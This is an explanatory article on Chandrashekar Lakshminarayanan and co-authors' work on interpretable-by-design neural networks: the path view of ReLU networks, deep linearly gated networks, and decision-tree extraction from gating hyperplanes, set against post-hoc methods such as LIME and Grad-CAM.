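# Chandrashekar Lakshminarayanan's case for interpretability by design over post-hoc explanation

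## 2020: Describing a neural network as a sum of paths

Interpretability by design means building a machine learning model so that a person can read from its structure how it computes its output. The more common practice, post-hoc explanation, uses a separate procedure to produce an account of a decision after training has finished. Chandrashekar Lakshminarayanan, an assistant professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, has argued in papers with several co-authors that neural networks should be interpretable by design. Lakshminarayanan taught at IIT Palakkad from 2018 to 2021, after working as a research scientist at Google DeepMind in London. The argument grew out of theoretical work from 2020 on how ordinary neural networks learn, which had little to do with explanation methods.

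### Explaining a model afterwards, or building one to be read

Suppose a bank trains a large neural network to approve or refuse loans, and a refused applicant asks why. The bank can run a second program that probes the network and reports that income counted most. This is a post-hoc explanation. If the bank had used a short decision tree, an officer could follow the branches that the application took (income below a threshold, two missed payments, refuse), and those branches would be the whole computation. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) gives linear regression, decision trees and generalised additive models, which add up a separate function of each input variable, as examples of models that can be read this way. *GFGE* (2026) defines post-hoc interpretability as the capacity to derive information about a trained model with an additional analytic method. An analyst can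 apply such a method to a readable model too, so the two approaches can overlap.

Many post-hoc methods are attribution methods, which score how much each part of the input mattered to an output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented one such method, gradient saliency, for image classifiers. It takes the derivative of a class's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all pixels, and drawing them as an image produces a saliency map.

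Grad-CAM uses the output of the last convolutional layer, which is a stack of coarse maps of the picture. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, then adds up the weighted maps. It keeps the positive part of the sum and stretches it over the picture as a heat map. LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example with patches of the picture greyed out, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and the coefficients are the explanation.

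All of these methods leave the network unchanged and return something much simpler than its full computation. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this reliance on approximations as the basic limitation of post-hoc methods. The faithfulness of these approximations, meaning how well they match what the model computes, is an empirical question that is still in dispute.

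### From gates to paths

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, here written q, and applies a fixed function to it. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, which outputs q when q is positive and zero otherwise. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, begin by writing it as a product:

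ReLU(q) = q · G(q), where G(q) = 1 if q > 0 and G(q) = 0 otherwise

G is the unit's gate, and q is the signal that the gate passes or stops. A trained network's weights are fixed, but its gates change with the input. Each input therefore switches on its own sub-network, and only the weights in that sub-network contribute to the output.

The path view follows from substituting this product into every layer. Take a network with two hidden layers and no constant (bias) terms. Let a, b and c be the weights of its successive layers, G the gates of the first hidden layer and G′ the gates of the second. Then

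ŷ(x) = Σₖ cₖ · G′ₖ(x) · q′ₖ(x)

q′ₖ(x) = Σⱼ bₖⱼ · Gⱼ(x) · qⱼ(x)

qⱼ(x) = Σᵢ aⱼᵢ · xᵢ

and replacing each q by its own sum leaves a single expression for the output:

ŷ(x) = Σᵢⱼₖ [xᵢ · Gⱼ(x) · G′ₖ(x)] · [aⱼᵢ · bₖⱼ · cₖ]

Every term belongs to one path, a route from input i through unit j and unit k to the output. The first bracket holds the input value times the gates along the route. Collected over all paths, these numbers form what Lakshminarayanan and Singh call the neural path feature, φ(x). The second bracket holds the product of the weights along the route, and the collection of these products is the neural path value, v. The output is the inner product of the two, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up:

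ŷ(x) = ⟨φ(x), v⟩

A path is active when all its gates are on. A path that starts at an input value of 2 and runs through weights of 0.5, −1 and 3 contributes −3 to the output while it is active and nothing otherwise. The same expansion works at any depth. It is exact and, unlike LIME, involves no fitting.

The sum can have a very large number of terms. A network with n inputs, w units in each hidden layer and d layers of weights has n · w^(d−1) paths to each output. The toy network that Lakshminarayanan and Singh draw, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units, has 18. The network they trained on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, had 128 units per hidden layer and five layers of weights, which gives about 210 billion paths to each output. Those paths run through only about 150,000 weights, so their values are far from independent, since changing one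 weight alters every path that runs through it.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh had presented the idea a few months earlier in a preprint, *Deep Gated Networks* (2020). It introduced the term "path-view" and used this view to give a simple explanation of why a network without bias terms, however large, can never learn to output 1 for some input and −1 for twice that input. Doubling the input doubles every q, so no q changes sign and no gate switches. The path feature therefore doubles, and so does the output.

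### Comparing inputs by the paths they share

Two inputs that activate many of the same paths depend on many of the same weights, so training on one affects the output for the other. The neural path kernel (a kernel is a measure of similarity between two inputs) puts a number on this. It is the inner product of the two path features. A path contributes only if it is active for both inputs, and then it contributes the product of the two input values at its start. Because the same number of shared active paths starts from every input coordinate, the sum splits into two factors:

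H(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ = ⟨x, x′⟩ · Λ(x, x′)

Here ⟨x, x′⟩ is the similarity of the raw inputs, and Λ(x, x′) is the number of paths from any one input coordinate that are active for both inputs. Λ can be computed without listing paths, because it equals the number of units that are on for both inputs in the first hidden layer, times the number in the second, and so on. The fraction of active paths that two inputs share therefore shrinks quickly with depth. If they share half of their active units in each of four hidden layers, they share a sixteenth of their active paths.

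Lakshminarayanan and Singh wanted this kernel to help explain why finite networks outperform infinitely wide ones. Theorists had been studying the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. As a network's width goes to infinity, the tangent kernel stops changing during training, and the network becomes equivalent to a method with a fixed measure of similarity. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues computed the exact kernel for infinitely wide convolutional networks and found that finite networks still did 5 to 6 percentage points better, so finite networks evidently learn something that infinite ones do not.

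Lakshminarayanan and Singh proposed that the missing factor is the learning of gates. Their main theorem covers a network whose gates stay fixed while its weights train. Each weight starts at +σ or −σ at random, independently of the gates. As the width goes to infinity, the tangent kernel at the start of training tends to a constant times the neural path kernel, d · σ^(2(d−1)) · H. In this idealised setting, the gates influence training only through the counts of shared active paths.

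In the NeurIPS reviews of *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020), the sharpest objection was to the independence assumption. In an ordinary ReLU network, the same weights carry the signal and set the gates, so a reviewer doubted that a theorem about a hypothetical network could establish much about real ones. The reviewer also found it rather obvious that active sub-networks matter, since they are what distinguish a ReLU network from a linear one. The experiments provide more informative evidence.

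### Separating the gates from the weights

In an ordinary network, changing the weights also changes the gates, so nobody can hold the gates fixed while training the weights. A deep gated network avoids this by using two networks of the same shape. The gating network, which Lakshminarayanan and Singh call the feature network, computes the gates from the input. The value network takes the same input, and each of its units multiplies its weighted sum by the gate of the matching unit in the gating network. The output comes only from the value network. Jonathan Fiat, Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz had separated gates from weights in this way in 2019, but analysed only networks with one hidden layer. Lakshminarayanan and Singh extended the analysis to any depth. They described the deep gated network as an idealised model for studying gates, not as a replacement for ReLU networks.

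They then trained several versions on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In one version, the gating network kept its random starting weights, so only the value network learned. In another, they copied the gating network from a fully trained ReLU network, froze it, and trained a value network from random weights. In another, they trained both networks together, using softened gates with values between 0 and 1 so that gradients could flow through them. Every model reached close to 100% accuracy on its training data, so the differences in test accuracy reflect how well each generalised. The table gives averages over five runs for two of the convolutional set-ups. These set-ups differ in whether the network averages its final maps over the whole image (pooling) and whether it was trained with Adam or plain stochastic gradient descent.

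| Model | Pooling, Adam | No pooling, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random gates | 67.09% | 58.92% |
| Gates and weights learnt in separate networks | 77.12% | 63.21% |
| Fixed learnt gates, weights trained afresh | 79.68% | 63.06% |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 80.32% | 67.02% |

Arora and colleagues' infinite-width kernel scores 77.43% on the same dataset. In the set-up with pooling, a finite network does worse than the kernel with random gates and better with learnt gates, so finite width cannot be the whole reason that real networks beat the kernel. Copied gates close about 95% of the accuracy gap between random gates and the ordinary network, even though every weight in the value network was trained from scratch. Lakshminarayanan and Singh also copied the gates at six points during a 60-epoch training run (an epoch is one pass through the data). Gates from epoch 10 gave about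 72%, and accuracy rose with each later copy, reaching 79.43%. They concluded from this that almost all the useful information in a trained ReLU network is in its gates.

That conclusion is too strong for some of their own results. Without pooling and with plain gradient descent, the copied gates recover only about half of the gap. Learning the gates and weights in separate networks gave 77.12% in the better set-up, slightly below the kernel, and Lakshminarayanan and Singh leave this case out when they group the models that beat the kernel. The gates also don't classify anything by themselves. A value network still has to learn from labelled examples, and with random gates it reaches 67%, where guessing would give 10%. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a trained network can lose all its trained weights and still keep most of its gain over one with random gates, provided the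 trained gates stay.

One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether gate learning was just ordinary feature learning. Lakshminarayanan and Singh answered that a network with random gates also learns features in its hidden layers, in the usual sense, but reaches only 67%. After the rebuttal, the reviewer accepted that standard feature learning could not explain the whole difference. Another reviewer complained that MNIST and CIFAR-10 were the only datasets, and that criticism still applies to this paper.

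### What remained unreadable

In the paper's closing statement on broader impact, Lakshminarayanan and Singh write that their decomposition "makes the inner workings of deep neural networks interpretable". They reason that each input has its own sub-network of active paths, and that learning amounts to rewiring those paths. The claim goes further than the evidence, because the paper contains no experiment in which a person reads off how a trained network reaches a decision, and the path view leaves a large obstacle to doing so.

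A list of active paths shows which weights took part in a decision but not why those paths were active, which depends on the gates. A gate in the first hidden layer switches where a weighted sum of the inputs crosses zero, which is a flat boundary in input space. A gate in the second layer depends on the outputs of first-layer units, so its boundary can bend wherever a first-layer gate switches, and each further layer can add more bends. The deep gated network of 2020 only moves this problem to its gating network, which is itself a ReLU network. In the experiments, most of the benefit of training had come from the gates, the part of the network that was hardest to describe. Lakshminarayanan and his colleagues' next architecture, the deep linearly gated network, makes the gating network linear up to the on/off decision.

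The number of paths is another difficulty, and it has led other researchers back to post-hoc explanation. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses gradients to pick a limited number of hidden units in each layer of an ordinary trained network, then computes the linear model for the path they form. The path view can therefore be used with either approach to interpretability.

Lakshminarayanan presented the work alone in an online seminar at the Indian Institute of Science on 21 January 2021, titled *Dismantling the deep neural network black box*. The abstract contrasts the path view with the standard account, in which early layers learn simple features and later layers learn more sophisticated ones. It also reports that the kernel becomes a sum of products in networks with skip connections, which let a signal bypass layers, and is "rotationally invariant" in convolutional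 networks. The abstract does not discuss saliency maps or any other post-hoc method, so the seminar is not evidence that he was already arguing against them.

The case for interpretability by design rests mainly on the joint papers. Co-authors gave the later talks on the linearly gated architecture. Mahesh Lorik Yadav presented *Half-space feature learning in neural networks* at IIT Madras in 2023, and Harish Guruprasad Ramaswamy spoke in IISc's *CNI Seminar Series* in 2025. Lakshminarayanan also shares a project on online teaching with Ramaswamy and Arun Rajkumar at IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI (CERAI). According to its description in CERAI's *Paradigms, Interpretable Models, Algorithms for AI-based Human in the Loop Learning*, a system that intervenes to keep a student on a course should be able to give an easily understood reason. The description does not specify whether the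 reason should come from the model's own structure or from a method applied afterwards.

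## 2021 to 2022: Making the gates linear, and the argument against explaining afterwards

Each layer of a ReLU network combines a linear step, the weighted sums, with a non-linear one, the ReLU. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality*, blame this entanglement for the opacity of deep networks. Only the final layer is linear, so a person can read a weight as the importance of an input only in that layer, and its inputs are hidden-layer outputs that have no simple relation to the pixels. The deep gated network of 2020 had separated the gates from the weights, but an ordinary ReLU network still produced the gates. The 2021 preprint removes the ReLUs from that network as well and calls the result a deep linearly gated network (DLGN).

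### How a DLGN computes its output

*Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function* (Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, gives the clearest definition. For two hidden layers, it is as follows.

The gating network takes the input x and applies one weight matrix after another, with nothing in between:

η₁(x) = W₁x

η₂(x) = W₂η₁(x) = (W₂W₁)x

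A unit's gate is 1 if its entry of η is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Successive matrix multiplications amount to one, so a gate at any depth depends on the sign of a single weighted sum of the raw inputs. Each gate therefore switches at a flat boundary in input space, its gating hyperplane, and is 1 in the half-space to one side.

The value network does not receive x at all. Its input is a constant vector of ones, which the first layer of weights turns into a fixed vector u₁. Writing G₁ and G₂ for the gates of the two layers and ∘ for entry-by-entry multiplication, it computes

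h₁(x) = G₁(x) ∘ u₁

h₂(x) = G₂(x) ∘ (U₂h₁(x))

ŷ(x) = ⟨u₃, h₂(x)⟩

Multiplying this out gives a sum over paths, as in the 2020 path view. A path through unit i of layer 1 and unit j of layer 2 has the value u₁[i] · U₂[j,i] · u₃[j], a fixed number. The output is the sum of the values of the active paths, and x affects it only by determining which paths are active.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh again soften the gates for training, this time with a steep sigmoid, so each path is strictly on or off only when the gates are hard.

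### A worked example

Take two inputs and two hidden layers of two units. The layer-1 gates are on when x₁ ≥ 0 and when x₂ ≥ 0. The layer-2 gates are on when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and when x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. The value weights are u₁ = (1, 2), U₂ = [[1, −1], [2, 1]] and u₃ = (1, −1). Four paths describe the whole model:

| Path (layer-1 unit, layer-2 unit) | Active when | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 |
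| (2, 1) | x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 · (−1) · 1 = −2 |
| (1, 2) | x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 1 · 2 · (−1) = −2 |
| (2, 2) | x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 · 1 · (−1) = −2 |

The input (2, 1) activates all four paths, so the output is 1 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −5. Calculating layer by layer gives the same result. Here h₁ = (1, 2), U₂h₁ = (−1, 4), both layer-2 gates are on, and ŷ = −1 − 4 = −5. The input (2, −1) switches off the second unit of layer 1, so only paths (1, 1) and (1, 2) remain and the output is 1 − 2 = −1. The layer-by-layer calculation again matches, with h₁ = (1, 0), U₂h₁ = (1, 2), and ŷ = 1 − 2 = −1.

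The four gating lines cut the plane into eight wedges, and the output is constant within each. With a ReLU gating network and the same weights, the last gate would depend on max(x₁, 0) − max(x₂, 0), which is positive only where x₁ is positive and larger than x₂. The edge of that region follows the diagonal down to the origin, then bends and continues down the vertical axis. Banerjee and colleagues call such boundaries "bent hyperplanes".

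### Withholding the image and shuffling the layers

The standard account, in which features are built up layer by layer, is hard to reconcile with a value network that never receives the image. In *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022) tested how much the value network depends on that layered structure. They used deep gated networks in which the gating network was still an ordinary, already trained ReLU network. In one test, they fed the value network a constant instead of the image. In another, they shuffled the gates, so that gates from the third gating layer might control the first layer of the value network. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

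| Network and dataset | Ordinary network | Deep gated network | Constant input | Shuffled gates | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.5 |

VGG-16 and ResNet-110 are standard image classifiers, and ResNet-110 has 110 layers and skip connections. When the gating network was trained from scratch alongside the value network, ResNet-110 scored 93.3% as a plain deep gated network and 92.9% with both changes, so the result does not depend on taking gates from a pretrained network.

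The neural path kernel explains this. In a fully connected network, its count of shared active paths is a product of one count per layer, so the order of the layer counts does not affect it. A constant input replaces the similarity of the raw images with a fixed number but does not change the counts. The image still affects the kernel through the gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh point out that stacking the layers matters, because putting all the gates in one long vector would add the layer counts instead of multiplying them. Strictly, the kernel describes training only for infinitely wide networks with fixed gates, and the experiments are the evidence that networks of ordinary width behave similarly.

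The shuffling was fairly mild. For the two small networks, the researchers tried all 23 possible reorderings of four layers. In VGG-16 and ResNet-110, layer widths differ from block to block, so they only reversed the order within each block, which left the middle layer of every three-layer block in VGG-16 where it was. They also fixed each order before training and kept it for testing, so the value network learned with its gates already shuffled. The experiment does not show that a trained network would still perform well if its gates were reshuffled. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Andreas Veit and colleagues that removing a single layer from a trained VGG network ruins its performance but hardly affects a ResNet's.

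### What the hidden layers can still tell

Researchers often draw the outputs of a network's hidden layers as images and look for edges, textures or parts of objects. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues drew such images for three deep gated networks that shared a gating network. One value network received the photograph, another the constant, and the third the constant with shuffled gates. They concluded from the images and the networks' accuracies that looking for visually meaningful representations in the value network's hidden layers is not meaningful.

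The evidence supports part of this argument. If value networks with different internal pictures classify about equally well, no particular picture is necessary for good classification. But a picture can still accurately describe the network it came from, much as two people can reach the same sum by different steps.

The conclusion does not carry over to ordinary networks. In a value network, the gates come from outside, so the hidden outputs do not affect them. In an ordinary ReLU network, as the 2022 preprint notes, the gating network and the value network are the same, so each hidden output helps determine which gates switch on in the next layer. A picture of a hidden layer in such a network therefore shows the signal that sets the gates, and the group locates most of what a network learns in the gates. Nobody can run the shuffling test on an ordinary network either, because its gates do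 not exist apart from its layers.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues go further and call the linear gating network the only useful source of interpretability in deep networks. The worked example shows why that claim is too strong. Its four gating lines determine where the output can change, but not its value on either side. Reversing the sign of u₃ would turn −5 into 5 and −1 into 1 without moving any gate. A person who wants to know why a DLGN refused a loan therefore needs the path values as well as the hyperplanes.

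### Rudin's objection and the 2022 argument

The group first argued explicitly against post-hoc explanation in the 2022 preprint, which Arun Rajkumar of IIT Madras co-wrote. The preprint describes a common practice in which researchers assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, choose accuracy, and then try to explain the resulting model with tools such as LIME and Grad-CAM. For an alternative, it draws on the work of Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University.

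*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) treats an explanation as a second model meant to reproduce most of the behaviour of a black box model. The explanation can't match the original everywhere, because if it did, it would be an interpretable model that could replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the person reading it usually can't tell which ones.

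Even if an explanation matches a model's outputs, it might not show how the model works, because two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to the model's predictions, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data, so a fitted model can use race to approximate a score that was calculated without it. She claims only that the fitted model could not show how COMPAS works, not that COMPAS is fair.

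She argues that saliency maps fail in a different way, because they indicate which part of an image a network focuses on but not what it does with that part. She illustrates this with a picture of a dog, for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks nearly identical to the map for "transverse flute".

Rudin also doubts that interpretable models have to be less accurate. She reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful variables. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules using age, sex and number of past offences predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When her team worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped them find errors in the data and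 improve the predictions by more than that. She grants that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she thinks designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues take one point from this, that the simpler models people use as explanations mostly do not mimic the computation they explain. They argue that the objection does not apply to the DLGN, because it comes from rearranging the computations of a ReLU network "in a mathematically principled manner". The 2021 preprint had already described the DLGN as "not an alternative architecture per se". The objection applies well to LIME, which fits a separate linear model to outputs. It applies less well to gradient saliency, because the gradient comes from the network's own computation, and Rudin's complaint about saliency maps is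 that they leave too much out.

### A rearrangement or a surrogate

The path view of 2020 rewrites the same function as a different sum, whereas the DLGN changes the function itself. Yadav and colleagues at IIT Madras compare the equations in their 2024 paper on half-space feature learning and name two differences. In the DLGN, the gates no longer pass through a ReLU between layers, and the paths take their values from a separate set of weights.

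Doubling the input shows that the functions differ. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output. In the DLGN of the worked example, (2, 1) and (4, 2) switch on the same gates and both give −5. Only a network that always outputs zero can do both. The DLGNs in these experiments also train from random starting weights on the labelled images, so their gates and weights don't come from any particular ReLU network. "Rearrangement" describes how the researchers arrived at the design, not a link between any two trained models.

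If a hospital or bank uses a DLGN to make its decisions, Rudin's faithfulness objection does not apply, because the list of active paths and their values is the computation. That list may still be hard for a person to understand. A fully connected DLGN with four hidden layers of 128 units has 512 gating hyperplanes and about 268 million paths. Rudin usually measures the readability of models for structured data by their sparsity, on the grounds that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

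A DLGN used to explain a ReLU network is the kind of second model that Rudin objects to. The later papers come close to this use. Yadav and colleagues call DLGNs "a faithful surrogate for ReLU nets", citing similar accuracy on small datasets and similar changes in the overlap of active paths during training. Banerjee and colleagues call the DLGN a "more transparent stand-in" for ReLU networks, in a paper that criticizes local post-hoc methods for having no guarantee of faithfulness. These similarities are reasons to expect that findings about one architecture will hold for the other, but they do not show that a given ReLU network decides a given case the way a DLGN does. Assuming that it does would repeat the COMPAS mistake.

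### The cost in accuracy

Lakshminarayanan and Singh reported that the DLGN recovered at least 83.78% of the accuracy of the standard network it was built to match. A ratio of accuracies makes the loss look small. In the 2022 preprint, the ratio is almost the same for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes), where the DLGN scored 61.5% and the standard network 73.4%. Their error rates were therefore 38.5% and 26.6%. The table gives test accuracies from that preprint, in per cent.

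| Model | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network | 37.8 | 15.4 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| DLGN | 87.0 | 61.5 | 87.9 | 62.5 |
| DLGN with max pooling | 92.1 | 69.1 | 89.5 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 93.6 | 73.4 | 94.0 | 72.7 |

The jump in accuracy from the top row to the next is the best argument for the design. A purely linear network classifies images poorly, but when the same kind of network is used only to switch gates in a value network, the combined model reaches 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call this "dual lifting" because the gates carry linear measurements of the image into the much larger space of paths.

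The remaining gap to the ordinary ResNet-110 comes mostly from making the gates linear. A deep gated network with ReLU gates, trained from scratch with a constant input, reached 93.3% on CIFAR-10. Separating the gates from the weights and using a constant input therefore lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and removing the ReLUs from the gating network lowered it by another 5.4.

With VGG-16, max pooling closes most of the gap. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each small patch of a map, where the plain DLGN takes the average. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues consider this a benign non-linearity because it only selects among its inputs, and they suggest interpreting it separately from the linear part. But the ReLU also selects the larger of two values, a weighted sum and zero. In VGG-16 the pooling follows convolutional layers, so it selects among weighted sums of pixels, and the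 gates after it no longer have flat boundaries. The model that reached 92.1% therefore lacks the half-space property in most of its layers.

The 2024 results show a similar gap. Yadav and colleagues report 89% accuracy for a ResNet-110 DLGN against 94% for the ReLU version on CIFAR-10, and 67% against 73% on CIFAR-100. With the smaller ResNet-34, the figures are 86% against 91% on CIFAR-10 and 51.6% against 56.7% on CIFAR-100. The DLGN kept up only in a five-layer convolutional network with 26 filters per layer, where it reached 73.2% on CIFAR-10 against 72.2% for the ReLU network. Both scores were far below those of good classifiers on that dataset.

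On images, then, the DLGN gives up accuracy for interpretability, a trade-off Rudin doubts is necessary, though her evidence comes mainly from structured data. The 2021 preprint calls the gap between DLGNs and standard networks "significantly large" and raises the question of what the ReLUs in the gating network contribute. Four years later, Banerjee and colleagues wrote that they had no insight into why bent hyperplanes could be better features than straight ones.

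## 2024 to 2025: Reading features and decision trees from the gates

If the gates hold most of what a network learns, a person who inspects a DLGN's gating hyperplanes should learn something about the data. Lakshminarayanan and his colleagues tried this in two papers, first on points around a circle and then on data whose labels came from a decision tree.

### Every path as a small expert

Yadav and colleagues at IIT Madras start from the mixture of experts, a 1991 design in which several models make predictions and a gating model selects which of them to use for each input. They apply the idea to a single network by treating every path as an expert:

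ŷ(x) = Σ f(π, x) · g(π, x)

The sum runs over all paths π. The factor f(π, x) is 1 if the path is active and 0 otherwise. The factor g(π, x) is the path's prediction, which is linear in the input for a ReLU network and a fixed number for a DLGN with a constant input. The formula restates the path view of 2020 with more emphasis on the region of inputs where each path is active.

In a DLGN with four hidden layers, the region where a path is active is the intersection of four half-spaces, so it is convex and in one piece. In a ReLU network the region may be neither, because a gate can switch on, off and on again along a straight line. Yadav and colleagues construct a ReLU network with one input in which a path is active between 0.5 and 1.5 and again between 2.5 and 3.5. In another example, a path's region jumps between half the plane and a quarter of it as one parameter crosses zero.

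They argue that this simplicity permits a "comprehensive global visualization of features", whereas saliency, activation and gradient maps are local. Each image needs its own saliency map, but one gating hyperplane determines whether a unit is on for every input.

The claim is sound for a single unit but weaker for the whole model. Path regions overlap, so one input usually lies in many of them, and the output depends on the sum of their values. The half-spaces are also hard to draw beyond two dimensions. A hyperplane for a 784-pixel image has 784 coefficients, and Yadav and colleagues plot half-spaces only for two-dimensional data.

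### What the half-spaces showed on a circle

Those data lie on a unit circle, and the number to predict varies slowly along the top half and rapidly along the bottom half. Yadav and colleagues trained a five-layer ReLU network with 16 units per layer, a DLGN, and a DLGN whose gates stayed fixed at their random starting values. The first two networks reached a loss below 0.01 in about 200 epochs. The DLGN with frozen gates needed more than 2,000, and its fitted curve still had rapid wiggles on the top half after 8,000.

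In the ReLU network and the ordinary DLGN, far more paths became active on the top half of the circle than on the bottom half. The imbalance was already visible when the loss had fallen only from 0.5 to 0.25. The ReLU network's path regions were too complicated to show how the imbalance arose. In the DLGN, Yadav and colleagues could plot the half-spaces, which showed that many units had turned to cover the top half. Of the four last-layer units in their main plot, three were on in roughly the top half.

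Training had therefore assigned most paths to the easier part of the problem. Yadav and colleagues regard this as a weakness of gradient descent and looked for it again in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They kept the labels of five classes, split each of the other five into five clusters, and randomly assigned the five remaining labels to those 25 clusters. Again, more paths were active on the simple classes than the scrambled ones. Active paths can also be counted in a ReLU network, so detecting the imbalance doesn't require a DLGN, but on the circle the half-spaces also showed which units caused it.

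Yadav and colleagues hypothesise that ReLU networks learn features in a similar way. The circle experiment is part of their case for using the DLGN as a surrogate, because the tangent kernel, fitted curve and active paths changed in similar ways in both networks. The two architectures differed in training accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the group's five-layer ReLU network reached 96.3% and the DLGN only 85.3%, although their test accuracies were about a point apart.

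### Exact sums and hidden boundaries

Banerjee and colleagues (2025) take the comparison with post-hoc methods further, objecting that methods based on local approximations, in which they include LIME and Grad-CAM, "suffer from a lack of faithfulness guarantees". They do not test either method, so they do not show how often such explanations mislead.

Their alternative is a "mechanistically interpretable" model, which they define as one whose output is exactly a sum of components that each have a simple structure. (The research field called mechanistic interpretability instead tries to recover the algorithms inside already trained networks.) A ReLU network satisfies the first part, because the path view is exact, but not the second, because its path regions can bend and split. A DLGN satisfies both. The definition doesn't limit the number of components, however, so a model with millions of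 paths can qualify.

To check whether the components correspond to anything in the data, the researchers needed data with a known structure. They generated labels from an oblique decision tree, in which each split tests whether a weighted sum of the inputs is positive. The tree's boundaries are flat, like those of an ordinary decision tree, but can run in any direction.

They measure how sharply a boundary f(x) = 0 separates the labels within a region R by

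γ(R, f) = ½ · | E[y | x in R, f(x) > 0] − E[y | x in R, f(x) < 0] |

where y is +1 or −1 and E is an average. Suppose that a tree first tests x₁. If x₁ is negative, the label is the sign of x₂, and otherwise it is the sign of x₃. If all combinations of signs are equally common, both sides of the boundary x₁ = 0 contain as many positive labels as negative ones, so γ over the whole space is 0. Among points with x₂ positive and x₃ negative, the label is +1 when x₁ is negative and −1 when x₁ is positive, so γ is 1. The first test matters a great deal, but only within some regions. An algorithm that looks for the single best first split would miss it.

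### Gates that moved to the tree's boundaries

In the main experiment, Banerjee and colleagues drew 30,000 points from the surface of a sphere in 100 dimensions. They labeled the points with a decision tree of depth 4, whose 15 tests used hyperplanes at right angles to one another. The DLGN had four hidden layers of 20 units, so it had 80 gating hyperplanes and 160,000 paths.

Banerjee and colleagues measured the distance between two hyperplanes by scaling the coefficients of each to unit length and taking the length of the difference, reversing one of the two if that made it shorter. Identical hyperplanes are at distance 0, and perpendicular ones at about 1.41. Before training, the closest gating hyperplane to each of the 15 tree boundaries was between 1.17 and 1.28 away. After training, it was between 0.05 and 0.10 away, an angle of less than 6 degrees. The root, the tree's first test,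 ended up with the most hyperplanes near it, with 13 of the 80 within 0.3. They conjecture that the boundaries in the labels attract the gates, and do so more strongly when a boundary separates the labels over a larger region.

This is good evidence that the gates learned the tree, and it doesn't depend on fitting an explanation afterwards. It does not show that a person could have read the tree from the gates. By the group's count, only 36 of the 80 hyperplanes finished within 0.3 of a tree boundary, so a reader who didn't know the tree would have had to work out which hyperplanes mattered.

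A larger network did worse in this respect. With 100 units per layer, 27 of the 400 hyperplanes were within 0.3 of the root, while four of the 15 boundaries had no hyperplane that close. Banerjee and colleagues say this happens because gradient descent is greedy and pulls many units towards the same boundary, and that neglecting the other boundaries harms accuracy on new data.

### Building a tree from the hyperplanes

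Banerjee and colleagues then used the clustering to build a tree without access to the original:

1. Train a DLGN on the data and multiply out its gating matrices to obtain every gating hyperplane.
2. Group the hyperplanes with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and ignores outliers.
3. Make the centre of the largest cluster the test at the root of the new tree.
4. Split the data along that hyperplane and repeat the procedure on each part with a newly trained DLGN.
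5. Stop when a part is small or contains only one label, and give it the majority label.

The finished tree needs no further training. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for data from trees of depth 4. A disjunctive normal network, an earlier design, learns unions of intersections of half-spaces.

| Model | 20 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 500 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLGN | 96.1 | 94.3 | 65.1 |
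| ReLU network | 90.6 | 82.3 | 62.1 |
| Tree extracted from DLGNs | 93.1 | 88.2 | 62.5 |
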